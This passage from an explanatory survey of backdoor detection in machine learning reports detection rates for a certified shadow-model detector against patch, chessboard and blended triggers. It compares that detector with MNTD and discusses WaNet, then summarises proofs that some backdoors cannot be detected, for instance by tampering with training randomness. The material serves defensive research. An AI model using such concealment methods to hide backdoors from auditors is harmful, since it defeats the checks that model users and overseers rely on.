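| Traffic signs, patch | 75% (5%) | 90% (15%) |
| Traffic signs, chessboard | 95% (80%) | 95% (85%) |
| Traffic signs, blended | 80% (20%) | 95% (35%) |
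| House numbers, patch | 75% (45%) | 95% (65%) |
| House numbers, chessboard | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| House numbers, blended | 80% (75%) | 90% (80%) |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 50% (5%) | 75% (25%) |
| CIFAR-10, chessboard | 100% (90%) | 100% (100%) |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 45% (30%) | 60% (40%) |

The false-alarm rate was zero except on CIFAR-10 with 20% removed, where it was 25%, about what the formula predicts. The guarantee covered few of the patch triggers because they change the image too much. In a separate test with very small random triggers, it covered 98% of attacks on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, 84% on house numbers and 40% on Tiny-ImageNet.

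Xiang and colleagues also ran MNTD, with its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms. It caught 36% of the backdoored models on average, compared with 77% for the certified detector with no outliers removed. MNTD did better on CIFAR-10 patches but caught almost none of the backdoored models on the other two datasets. The certified detector also needs far fewer shadow models, and cutting them from 100 to 10 made little difference to most of its results.

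WaNet, an existing attack, uses a subtle warping that differs from image to image as its trigger. The certified detector does not detect it and cannot guarantee detection, because noise destroys the trigger. But the defender can also use noise to weaken the attack. When Xiang and colleagues added small amounts of noise to each input many times and took the model's majority answer, WaNet's success rate dropped quickly with little loss of ordinary accuracy. They hope that future guarantees will together cover every attack, so that any backdoor is either robust enough to detect or weak enough to disable. Large triggers are still a gap in this plan.

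### Backdoors that no detector can find

No practical detector can catch every possible backdoor, at least when the defender sees only a model's answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who controls training can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient algorithm can tell the 
result from the original by querying it. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the problem.

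The proof in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it is right, no choice of queries, shadow models or random meta-classifier can make MNTD or any other practical output-based detector catch every backdoor.

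This result is consistent with the certified detector's guarantee. If an undetectable backdoor met the guarantee's condition, the detector would always raise an alarm on the backdoored model. It would then have to raise one almost as often on the clean original, or the alarm could be used to distinguish the two models. These false alarms would exceed the guaranteed bound wherever it applies. Undetectable backdoors must therefore generally fail to meet the condition, for example because their triggers don't survive noise.

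A defender who can read the weights is better off, but still not safe. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for certain learning algorithms that use random features, an attacker can hide a backdoor even from a defender who has the weights and the training data, again under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker can use the prescribed algorithm and data, and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. This result doesn't cover every kind of network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* also argues that one of these backdoors is weak, because someone who doesn't know about it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well. The same paper proves that some backdoors can't be detected by any algorithm, however much computing power it uses.

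Detection has statistical limits as well as cryptographic ones. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) derives bounds on any detector's performance and evaluates them for commonly used datasets. It finds that universal detection is possible only when the data can take very few values, which rules out ordinary photographs. A detector therefore has to rely on assumptions about the attack, and in a shadow-model detector these are set by the choice of poisoned shadow models.

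These theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that every attacker can make one. The cryptographic results of Goldwasser and colleagues concern an attacker who trains the model, such as a dishonest publisher. Someone who can only slip poisoned examples into another person's training data has much less control over the final weights, and a federated client controls only its own updates. The title of an October 2026 paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes the same distinction. The proofs don't rule out a detector that reliably catches backdoors made by poisoning data, the kind most shadow sets contain.

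A backdoor that can't be detected may still be removable, and a 2025 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues examines how to remove backdoors without detecting them. But Xu and colleagues argue that defenders should detect a backdoor before trying to remove it, because repairing every model takes a lot of computation and can make clean models less accurate. Reese and colleagues say that no current method can guarantee complete removal.
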